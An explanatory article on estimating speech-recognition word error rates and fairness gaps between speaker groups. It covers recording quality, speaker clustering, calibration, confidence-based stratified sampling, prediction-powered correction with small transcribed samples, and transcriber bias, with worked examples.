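In *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance*, Li, Cohen and Pakhomov (2024) tested Whisper large-v2 on CORAAL's interviews with African Americans. WER was 56% for speakers from Princeville, North Carolina, and 25% to 27% for speakers from two places in Georgia. The Princeville interviews were recorded on magnetic tape, while the Georgia interviews were recorded digitally. WER was 29% on 316 utterances by Princeville residents in a professionally recorded documentary. Recording quality may therefore explain most of the difference between the places, although the documentary and the interviews could differ in other ways.

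Huo and colleagues found that Whisper becomes overconfident in heavy noise, so mean confidence may understate the effect of poor recordings. To reduce such problems, *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2026) compares groups only within each dataset. A company could likewise compare callers who used the same kind of phone line and called about the same subject.

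The make-up of the groups can also make a comparison misleading. Qwen3-ASR 1.7B had a WER of 6.8% for men and 3.1% for women on Fair-Speech, but 8.0% for both on Common Voice. Ginjala and colleagues suggest that using the same sentences for everyone reveals differences between voices that varied sentences hide. Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026) point out in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* that the men in Fair-Speech are far more likely than the women to be African American, which probably explains part of the gap.

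The results by first language support the second explanation. Whisper large-v3 had a WER of 8.2% for people whose first language was English and 3.8% for those whose first language was Mandarin. Ginjala and colleagues attribute this difference to ethnicity, because the native English speakers in Fair-Speech were disproportionately Black or Native American.

Having everyone read the same sentences removes differences in topic and vocabulary. This is useful for studying voices, but Herron and colleagues note that it can misrepresent the recognizer's everyday performance if the groups normally use different words.

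Utterance length raises a similar issue. Suppose that, for each of two groups, a recogniser gets 80% of words right in short replies, with a mean confidence of 0.90, and 95% right in long ones, with a mean confidence of 0.96. The first group speaks 20% of its words in short replies, and the second speaks 60%.

| | First group | Second group | Gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all words | 92% | 86% | 6.0 |
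| Mean confidence, all words | 0.948 | 0.924 | 2.4 |
| Accuracy, short replies | 80% | 80% | 0.0 |
| Accuracy, long replies | 95% | 95% | 0.0 |

The second group's transcripts are worse by six points, but the recogniser has no more trouble with that group's voices. The overall confidence gap of 2.4 points is therefore a wrong estimate of both the difference in transcript quality and the difference due to voice. Comparing mean confidence separately for short and long replies would correctly show no difference between the voices, but only because calibration in this example depends on length alone.

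### Why the number of speakers matters

Words from one caller share a voice, an accent and often a phone line, so their errors are related. A thousand words from five callers are much weaker evidence about an accent than a thousand words from 100 callers.

Liu and colleagues account for this with a mixed-effects Poisson model. The number of errors in utterance j by speaker i follows a Poisson distribution with mean λᵢⱼ, where

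ln λᵢⱼ = ln Nᵢⱼ + μ_group + rᵢ + θ·xᵢⱼ.

Here N is the number of words in the reference transcript and μ is the effect of the speaker's group. The speaker's own effect, r, comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The last term adjusts for measured factors x, such as noise or age. After these adjustments, the ratio of the two groups' error rates is exp(μ₁ − μ₂).

The model was tested on simulated data in which two groups had the same true error rate and each had 5,000 utterances of ten words. The table shows how often each method wrongly found a statistically significant difference between the groups. A method that works properly should do so about 5% of the time.

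| Speakers per group | Variation between speakers (σ) | Ignoring speakers | Mixed-effects model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.2 | 8.0% | 4.8% |
| 500 | 0.4 | 14.9% | 4.5% |
| 100 | 0.2 | 16.6% | 5.0% |
| 100 | 0.4 | 42.6% | 5.2% |

In another simulation, the groups differed only in how often a separate factor, such as background noise, was present. The factor raised errors by about 11% and affected 90% of one group's utterances and 10% of the other's. A direct comparison found a false difference 83% of the time, compared with 5% when the model included the factor. The model can adjust only for factors that the evaluator has recorded.

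Ignoring which speaker each utterance came from also gave contradictory results on real recordings. On LibriSpeech's clearer test set, men's WER was 0.86 times women's (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 0.97). On the harder set, it was 1.34 times women's (1.23 to 1.46). Both differences appeared significant, but the sets had only 40 and 33 speakers, and neither difference was significant with the mixed-effects model.

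Herron and colleagues recommend calculating an error rate for each speaker and then averaging the rates within each group. The result can differ considerably from the error rate for all the group's words pooled together. If one caller speaks 900 words with 5% errors and another speaks 100 words with 25% errors, the pooled rate is 7% and the average of the two callers' rates is 15%. Pooling measures how much of the archive is wrong, while averaging by speaker gives each caller equal weight. The evaluator should weight confidence and accuracy the same way, or the identity for the two groups will no longer hold.

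More words per speaker cannot fully make up for having few speakers. Herron and colleagues estimate that detecting a ten-point gap takes about 35 speakers per group when speakers' error rates have a standard deviation of 15 points. The evaluator can estimate the calibration gaps only from callers with transcripts. If there are only a handful of them, the correction remains uncertain, even if the archive contains thousands of callers and so gives a very precise mean confidence for each group.

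### A calibration curve for each group

Ji, Smyth and Steyvers (2020), in *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?*, combine a small number of labelled examples with many unlabelled scores. They fit a separate calibration curve for each group,

f(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−c − a ln s + b ln(1 − s))),

where s is the raw score and a, b and c are fitted numbers. If a = b = 1 and c = 0, the curve leaves every score unchanged. If a = b, it is the same as logistic scaling.

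The method assumes that the groups' values of a, b and c come from a common distribution, so the curve for a group with few labels is estimated partly from the other groups' data. This makes the curve more stable but can hide part of a real difference in calibration.

For a recogniser, s would be a word's confidence and f(s) the estimated probability that the word is correct. The estimated accuracy for a group would be

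A = (correct labelled words + sum of f(s) over unlabelled words) / all output words.

Suppose a group has 10,000 output words. The company has reference transcripts for 200 of these words, and 176 of the 200 are correct. The other 9,800 have a mean confidence of 0.94 before adjustment with the group's curve and 0.885 after. The group's estimated accuracy is (176 + 9,800 × 0.885) / 10,000, or 88.5%. Repeating the calculation with many plausible curves for each group gives a range for the accuracy gap between groups.

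Ji and colleagues tested the method on classifiers that make yes-or-no predictions from records about people. The table shows the average error in the estimated accuracy gap, in percentage points, for one kind, a small neural network. Each estimate used a total of ten labelled examples across both groups.

| Data | Groups compared | Labels alone | Labels and calibrated scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | Age | 15.9 | 2.5 |
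| German credit | Age | 34.6 | 5.0 |
| Reoffending | Race | 31.5 | 4.2 |
| Ricci job promotions | Race | 23.5 | 14.6 |

Adding calibrated scores gave the lowest average error in all 40 combinations of classifier, dataset and group attribute. But ten labels are too few to determine two calibration curves. The method starts by assuming that the raw scores are roughly right, and with so few labels the estimates depend heavily on those scores. It could do much worse with a recogniser whose scores are badly inflated for one accent. Even errors of two to five points would be as large as many of the gaps on Fair-Speech.

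More labels help, but the calibration curves may still have the wrong shape. Ji and colleagues prove that the error in the expected gap is at most the sum of the two groups' average calibration errors after fitting. They also found that the method's uncertainty ranges tended to become too narrow as labels were added, probably because the curves did not fit exactly. In one test with 200 labels, the average error in estimating the gap in true positive rates was 1.6 points with calibrated scores and 0.7 with labels alone.

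Applying the method to speech would require at least two changes. The method treats labelled examples as independent, but 200 words from four callers are not. The evaluator could account for this by letting each speaker's curve vary around the group's curve, much as the mixed-effects model gives each speaker a separate error rate. The evaluator would also have to estimate deletions separately for each group.

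## Correcting the estimate with a small transcribed sample

An evaluator can estimate an archive's error rate from human transcripts of a small random sample, without using confidence scores. The scores can make the estimate more precise if the evaluator uses them to choose which recordings to transcribe or to adjust the result afterwards. Either way, inaccurate scores make the estimate less precise but do not bias it, as long as the sample is random.

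### Sampling by confidence

Suppose an archive has 10,000 utterances of ten words each, and the company can afford to transcribe 200 of them. A simple random sample may happen to contain too many clear utterances or too many difficult ones. Stratified sampling prevents this. The evaluator sorts the utterances into bins by confidence, transcribes a random sample from each bin, and weights each bin's error rate by the bin's share of the archive. Here is an invented archive with three bins:

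| Confidence | Utterances | WER | Standard deviation, points | Transcripts, proportional | Transcripts, Neyman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 7,000 | 4% | 7 | 140 | 102 |
| Middle | 2,000 | 14% | 13 | 40 | 54 |
| Low | 1,000 | 39% | 21 | 20 | 44 |

Let bin i contain Nᵢ of the archive's N utterances. If the evaluator transcribes nᵢ of them and finds a mean error rate ȳᵢ with standard deviation sᵢ, then

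estimated error rate = Σᵢ (Nᵢ/N) × ȳᵢ

variance of the estimate = Σᵢ (Nᵢ/N)² × sᵢ² / nᵢ.

Proportional sampling takes transcripts from each bin in proportion to its share of the archive. Neyman allocation makes the number of transcripts from each bin, nᵢ, proportional to Nᵢ × sᵢ, the bin's size times the standard deviation of its error rates. This minimises the variance of the estimate by taking more transcripts from bins where error rates vary more. In the example, where the true error rate is 9.5%, the 95% confidence interval extends 2.1 percentage points either side of the estimate with a simple random sample, 1.5 with proportional sampling and 1.3 with Neyman allocation.

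The weights are essential when the bins' shares of the sample differ from their shares of the archive. Averaging the 200 transcripts in the last column without weights would give an estimate of 14.4%, because low-confidence utterances make up 22% of the sample but only 10% of the archive.

Pylkkönen and colleagues at Amazon tested the method on about 90,000 transcribed German voice searches from over a thousand speakers. They repeatedly drew samples of 10,000 utterances and estimated the share of utterances with at least one error. The table shows the relative error within which 95% of the estimates fell.

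| Sampling method | Range of estimates |
|---|---|
| Simple random sample | ±4.7% |
| Ten bins, proportional | ±3.9% |
| Ten bins, Neyman | ±3.6% |
| Twenty bins, proportional | ±3.7% |
| Twenty bins, Neyman | ±3.5% |

The paper concludes that stratified sampling needs about 30% fewer transcripts for the same precision. The range narrows with the square root of the sample size, so the figures for ten bins imply 31% fewer transcripts with proportional sampling and 41% fewer with Neyman allocation. Using more than 20 bins gave no further improvement.

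They also tried sorting utterances by background noise and by voice pitch, which would have kept the bins independent of the recogniser. Neither improved on random sampling. Noisy recordings and unusual voices had higher error rates, but most errors occurred in utterances with ordinary noise and pitch.

Real utterances differ in length, so the evaluator has to estimate errors and reference words separately. With ēᵢ errors and r̄ᵢ reference words per utterance in bin i,

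WER = Σᵢ (Nᵢ/N) ēᵢ / Σᵢ (Nᵢ/N) r̄ᵢ.

Suppose 80% of utterances average 12 words and 0.5 errors, and the other 20% average 5 words and 1.5 errors. Across all utterances, the average is 0.7 errors and 10.6 words, so WER is 0.7 / 10.6, or 6.6%.

Pylkkönen and colleagues derived an allocation rule for this ratio. It amounts to Neyman allocation applied to e − WER × r, the number of errors above or below that expected from an utterance's length. (The published formula appears to be missing a square on the average number of errors.) Allocating transcripts by whether utterances contained any error instead made the range of WER estimates 6% to 8% wider.

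### When unequal sampling backfires

Neyman allocation requires the standard deviation in each bin, which a company without transcripts does not know. The company could estimate it from the confidence scores, since a score near 1 implies that almost every outcome is the same, but this is risky if the scores are overconfident.

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, measured the risk of using automatic scores to allocate human labels on 19 question-answering systems. An automatic judge scored whether the cited evidence supported each answer, and human labels served as the ground truth. Compared with proportional sampling, the effect of score-based allocation on mean squared error ranged from a 50% reduction to a 72% increase. In the worst case, answers in the top bin had scores near 1, but only 77% were right. Score-based allocation gave that bin five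 labels instead of 25, although it still contained much of the uncertainty.

A recogniser that outputs nonsense with high confidence during pauses or heavy noise could cause the same problem. Liu, Zou and colleagues recommend starting with proportional sampling, which doesn't require guessing the deviations. The number of bins should also suit the number of labels available. In one of their tests with 100 labels, using ten bins for each of four task groups left 30 of the 40 bins with only two labels each, and five bins per group worked better.

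### Adding the average error of the prediction

If the company already has transcripts of a simple random sample, it can use confidence to adjust the result. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a general method for combining a few true outcomes with many predictions. Let f be an utterance's confidence-implied error rate and y its true error rate. With N untranscribed and n transcribed utterances,

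corrected estimate = (mean of f over the N untranscribed) + (mean of y − f over the n transcribed).

Suppose the implied error rate is 6.0% on 10,000 untranscribed utterances of equal length. On 200 transcribed utterances, the implied rate is 5.5% and the actual rate is 9.0%. The scores therefore understate the error rate by 3.5 points on the sample, and the corrected estimate is 6.0% + 3.5% = 9.5%. The corrected estimate is higher than the 9.0% from the transcripts alone because the sample's lower implied rate indicates that it was slightly easier than the untranscribed utterances.

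The 95% interval extends either side of the estimate by

1.96 × √(s²(y − f)/n + s²(f)/N),

where s² is the variance. Suppose the standard deviation across utterances is 0.15 for the true error rate and 0.10 for the implied rate, and their correlation is 0.7. The variance of y − f is then

0.15² + 0.10² − 2 × 0.7 × 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.0115,

about half the 0.0225 for y alone. The interval is 9.5% ± 1.5 points, compared with 9.0% ± 2.1 points from the transcripts alone.

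Treating the implied error rates as true would give 6.0% ± 0.2 points, a narrow interval around the wrong value. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) found the same problem when comparing machine translation systems in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* The 95% intervals from one automatic metric contained the true difference between systems only about 30% of the time. Correcting them with human scores brought coverage close to 95%, and the intervals were still narrower than those from human scores alone.

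Like a calibration map, the method assumes that the transcribed and untranscribed utterances come from the same population, and that nobody fitted the predictions to the transcribed sample. Recalibrating the scores on the same 200 utterances will make the scores look more accurate than they are.

### How much weight to give confidence

If confidence is only weakly related to errors, the full correction adds noise. With a correlation of 0.2 in the example, the interval would be ±2.3 points, worse than the ±2.1 from transcripts alone. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, therefore add a weight λ:

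estimate = (mean of y over the transcribed) + λ × (mean of f over the untranscribed − mean of f over the transcribed).

A weight of 0 ignores the confidence scores, and a weight of 1 gives the full correction. The weight that minimises the variance is

λ = Cov(y, f) / ((1 + n/N) × s²(f)).

The best weight for the correction is 1.03 in the original example, so the full correction, which has a weight of 1, was almost ideal. With a correlation of 0.2, the best weight is 0.29 and the interval is ±2.0 points, slightly narrower than with transcripts alone.

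Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic describe the weighted method as "essentially never worse" than using labels alone. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *No Free Lunch* that the method can do worse than labels alone when there are few labels, because the evaluator has to estimate the weight from them. With n labels, normally distributed data and a very large unlabelled set, the method helps only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2). This threshold is 0.24 for 20 labels and 0.07 for 200.

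Using the same labels to choose the weight and calculate the interval can also make the interval too narrow. In a test on protein data with 20 labels, 95% intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time, even though the predictions correlated with the outcomes at 0.81. Mani and colleagues recommend splitting the labels in half, using each half to choose the weight for the other, and averaging the two results. Splitting raises the required correlation to 0.35 for 20 labels and 0.10 for 200.

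### Correcting WER and its interval

When utterances differ in length, the evaluator can correct the number of errors and the number of reference words separately. Take these averages per utterance:

| | Untranscribed, predicted | Transcribed, predicted | Transcribed, actual | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 0.72 | 0.66 | 1.10 | 1.16 |
| Words | 12.0 | 12.1 | 12.3 | 12.2 |

The predictions are the expected number of wrong words and the length of the recogniser's output. The corrected WER is 1.16 / 12.2 = 9.5%. The actual errors include deletions, so this correction accounts for missing words.

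The interval must also be widened if utterances from the same caller have correlated prediction errors. Suppose the 200 transcribed utterances are ten from each of 20 callers, and the correlation between the errors of two utterances from one caller is 0.1. The variance is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as large, so the interval grows from ±1.5 to about ±2.1 points, which cancels the whole benefit of using confidence. Picking utterances at random from the entire archive largely avoids the problem, because few of them will share a caller.

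A practical way to calculate the interval is the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data and recalculates the result. Liu and Peng (2019), in *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap*, resample whole speakers or conversations instead of single utterances. They simulated two recognisers whose errors were strongly correlated within blocks of 30 utterances. Ordinary 95% bootstrap intervals for the difference in WER contained the true difference 41% of the time, while blockwise intervals contained it 96% of the time. On real data, resampling whole blocks made the intervals about 1.5 times as wide for conversations and twice as wide for meetings.

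*A Note on the Prediction-Powered Bootstrap* (2024) applies resampling to prediction-powered estimates, including the weight λ. For an archive of calls, an evaluator could resample whole callers, both transcribed and untranscribed, and recalculate the corrected WER each time.

### How many transcripts to buy

The saving depends on ρ, the correlation between predicted and true error rates. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, show that when the unlabelled set is very large, predictions reduce the number of labels needed by a share of about ρ². For a 95% interval of ±h, the requirement is

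n ≈ (1.96 × s(y) / h)² × (1 − ρ²).

The table applies this to utterances with a standard deviation of 15 points. It assumes that errors in different utterances are independent.

| Interval | Transcripts alone | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.7 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±2 points | 220 | 200 | 160 | 110 | 40 |
| ±1 point | 860 | 790 | 650 | 440 | 160 |
| ±0.5 points | 3,460 | 3,150 | 2,590 | 1,760 | 660 |

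At ρ = 0.7, an interval of ±1 point requires 420 fewer transcribed utterances. At ten words each, those utterances are about 28 minutes of speech, which would cost $40 to $85 to transcribe at the US prices quoted at the start. For one overall error rate, that saving may not justify the extra analysis. The analysis is more worthwhile when the company needs a separate estimate for each of many accents, or when only expensive specialists can transcribe the speech.

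Chen and colleagues planned three medical and biological studies, with these results:

| Quantity estimated | Unlabelled items | ρ² | Labels alone | Labels with predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between the shares of two cell types | 500 | 0.98 | 785 | 306 |
| Mean blood pressure | 2,000 | 0.26 | 187 | 142 |
| Share of skin images showing melanoma | 10,000 | Below 0.05 | 1,334 | 1,296 |

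The first study saved less than ρ² suggests because it had only 500 unlabelled cells. In simulations, most of the benefit came once there were 10 to 20 times as many unlabelled items as labelled ones, which a large archive of calls easily provides.

A score can discriminate well and still save almost no labels. In the melanoma study, the AUC was 0.83, but only 1.8% of the images showed melanoma, and the predictions explained very little of the variation. The same can happen with word errors. In the invented check set of 1,000 words used earlier to explain calibration, AUC is 0.76 but ρ² is only about 0.14, so the scores would save about 14% of the labels. An evaluator should therefore use the correlation from a small pilot sample, rather than a published AUC, to plan how many labels to collect. Chen and colleagues warn that their formulas are least accurate below about 25 labels, and they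 leave clustered data, such as many utterances from each caller, to later work.

The correlation that matters for comparing two recognisers is between the difference in their actual errors and the difference in their predicted errors on the same recordings. Each recogniser's confidence may track its own errors well because background noise lowers confidence and raises errors. If noise affects both recognisers equally, however, this doesn't help show which is better. Gao and colleagues average the squared correlation between differences over pairs of systems to choose the automatic metric that saves the most human labels. The same average could be used to compare confidence with other available scores, such as the word difference rate against a third recogniser.

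When two recognisers are compared, both should transcribe the same sampled recordings. Using different recordings for each system increased the variance of the corrected comparison by 11% to 167% on average across the six translation datasets. Gao and colleagues also found that the usual test could produce false positives too often when there were few labels, and they offer a permutation test as an alternative.

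### Choosing between bins and correction

Sampling by confidence and correcting by confidence use much of the same information. In the examples above, each reduced the interval from ±2.1 to ±1.5 points, but using both would not double the gain. After Liu, Zou and colleagues sorted items into ten bins, even the best possible linear correction reduced the mean squared error by only 1% to 5%. More flexible corrections did no better on their preference datasets.

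An evaluator who has not yet chosen which recordings to transcribe can therefore sample proportionally from bins and skip the correction. The correction is more useful when the transcripts already exist, or when there are too few to fill several bins.

### Estimating the gap between two groups

To compare two groups of speakers, the evaluator draws a random sample within each group and corrects each group's estimate separately. Here is an invented example with 200 transcribed utterances per group:

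| | First group | Second group | Gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implied error rate, untranscribed | 5.0% | 6.0% | 1.0 |
| Implied error rate, transcribed | 5.2% | 5.8% | 0.6 |
| Actual error rate, transcribed | 7.0% | 13.0% | 6.0 |
| **Corrected error rate** | **6.8%** | **13.2%** | **6.4** |

The scores understate the error rate by 1.8 points for the first group and 7.2 for the second. Applying the average correction of 4.5 points to both groups would leave the estimated gap between them at 1.0 point, no matter how many transcripts the evaluator bought. Correcting each group separately gives an interval of ±2.1 points for the gap, compared with ±2.9 from transcripts alone, assuming the same standard deviations and correlation as before. Unlike the Bayesian calibration of Ji and colleagues, this correction does not depend on choosing the right shape of curve.

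For an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of Δ at the usual 5% significance level, Chen and colleagues' formula for equal samples is

n per group ≈ (2.8/Δ)² × [s₁²(1 − ρ₁²) + s₂²(1 − ρ₂²)].

With standard deviations of 15 points, detecting a two-point gap between groups takes about 880 utterances per group using transcripts alone. Using confidence as well reduces this to about 450 if its correlation with error is 0.7 in both groups, or about 630 if it is 0.7 in one and 0.3 in the other. Confidence may well be less informative for the group with the worse transcripts, so the pilot sample should include both groups.

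The same formula can give the number of speakers needed instead of the number of utterances. For a ten-point gap, without using confidence scores, it gives 35 speakers per group, the number Herron and colleagues recommend. A correlation of 0.7 between speakers' predicted and actual error rates would reduce this to 18, but the formula is unreliable with so few speakers.

Proportional sampling by confidence also works within groups, though the gain may be small. Liu, Zou and colleagues tested it on the difference in a chatbot's ratings against two groups of opponents. Sampling proportionally from confidence bins reduced the mean squared error by 7% or 14%, depending on the automatic judge. The best linear correction would have removed about another 2%.

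### Transcribing without the recogniser's output

All these methods treat the human transcripts as correct. If transcribers start from the recogniser's own output, they may leave some of its mistakes in place, and the correction will be too small. If the true WER is 9.5% and transcribers miss a quarter of the errors, the measured WER will be about 7.1%, and neither more transcripts nor better confidence scores will reveal the difference.

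Strope and colleagues found this bias in Google's human transcripts. It can also understate the gap in error rates between groups. Suppose two groups have true error rates of 7% and 13%, and transcribers approve 10% of the errors for the first group but 30% for the second because the accent is unfamiliar. The measured rates will be 6.3% and 9.1%, which reduces the gap from 6.0 points to 2.8.

The number of mistakes left in a corrected transcript depends on the transcribers and the time they have. *A Recorded Debating Dataset (2017)* reports that starting from a recogniser's output can halve transcription time with similar quality. However, the project accepted only the nine of 15 trained candidates whose test transcripts were at least 98% accurate, and the paper warns that less careful transcribers may miss errors. In *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction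 of Automatic Speech Recognition (2025)*, groups of people correcting live captions reduced WER only from 9.3% to 6.2%. This result is closer to a worst case, because live correction allows much less time than ordinary transcription.

An evaluator can check for the problem by having other people transcribe part of the sample from the audio alone. *Beyond Aggregate WER (2026)* did this for online Spanish lessons, whose reference transcripts were corrected Zoom captions. The two versions agreed on 92% of words, but the check covered only 5.6 minutes of audio. The 8% disagreement is also large compared with the best recogniser's WER of 11.5% on teachers' Spanish. Evaluators would need a second transcript made from the audio alone to tell how much of the disagreement came from Zoom's mistakes and how much from ordinary differences between transcribers.

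Ordinary differences between transcribers can be large. In *Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts (2024)*, four human transcripts of the same African American English speech differed from one another by 10% to 20%, measured in the same way as WER. The closest two came from the same company and followed the same style guide. A comparison between groups should therefore use the same transcribers and the same written rules for both.

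Under the guidelines in *Beyond Aggregate WER*, transcribers write what they hear without correcting grammar, keep repetitions and unfinished words, and mark unclear speech instead of guessing. Marked passages need a scoring rule, because dropping them removes difficult audio from the sample. Strope and colleagues excluded about 28% of their dictation recordings because two transcribers did not agree closely enough, and they acknowledge that this biased the test towards speech that people could transcribe reliably.

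### What to report

A report of a corrected error rate should include:

- the estimate and its interval, beside the estimates from confidence alone and from transcripts alone;
- the numbers of transcribed utterances, words and speakers, for each group if the report compares groups;
- how the evaluator drew the sample, including any bins, weights and excluded recordings;
- whether transcribers saw a recogniser's output, which recogniser produced it, and how closely independent transcripts agreed;
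- the recogniser's version and settings, the confidence formula and the rules for comparing texts;
- the correlation between predicted and actual errors, the weight λ, and the data used to choose it;
- how the interval accounts for several utterances from one speaker.
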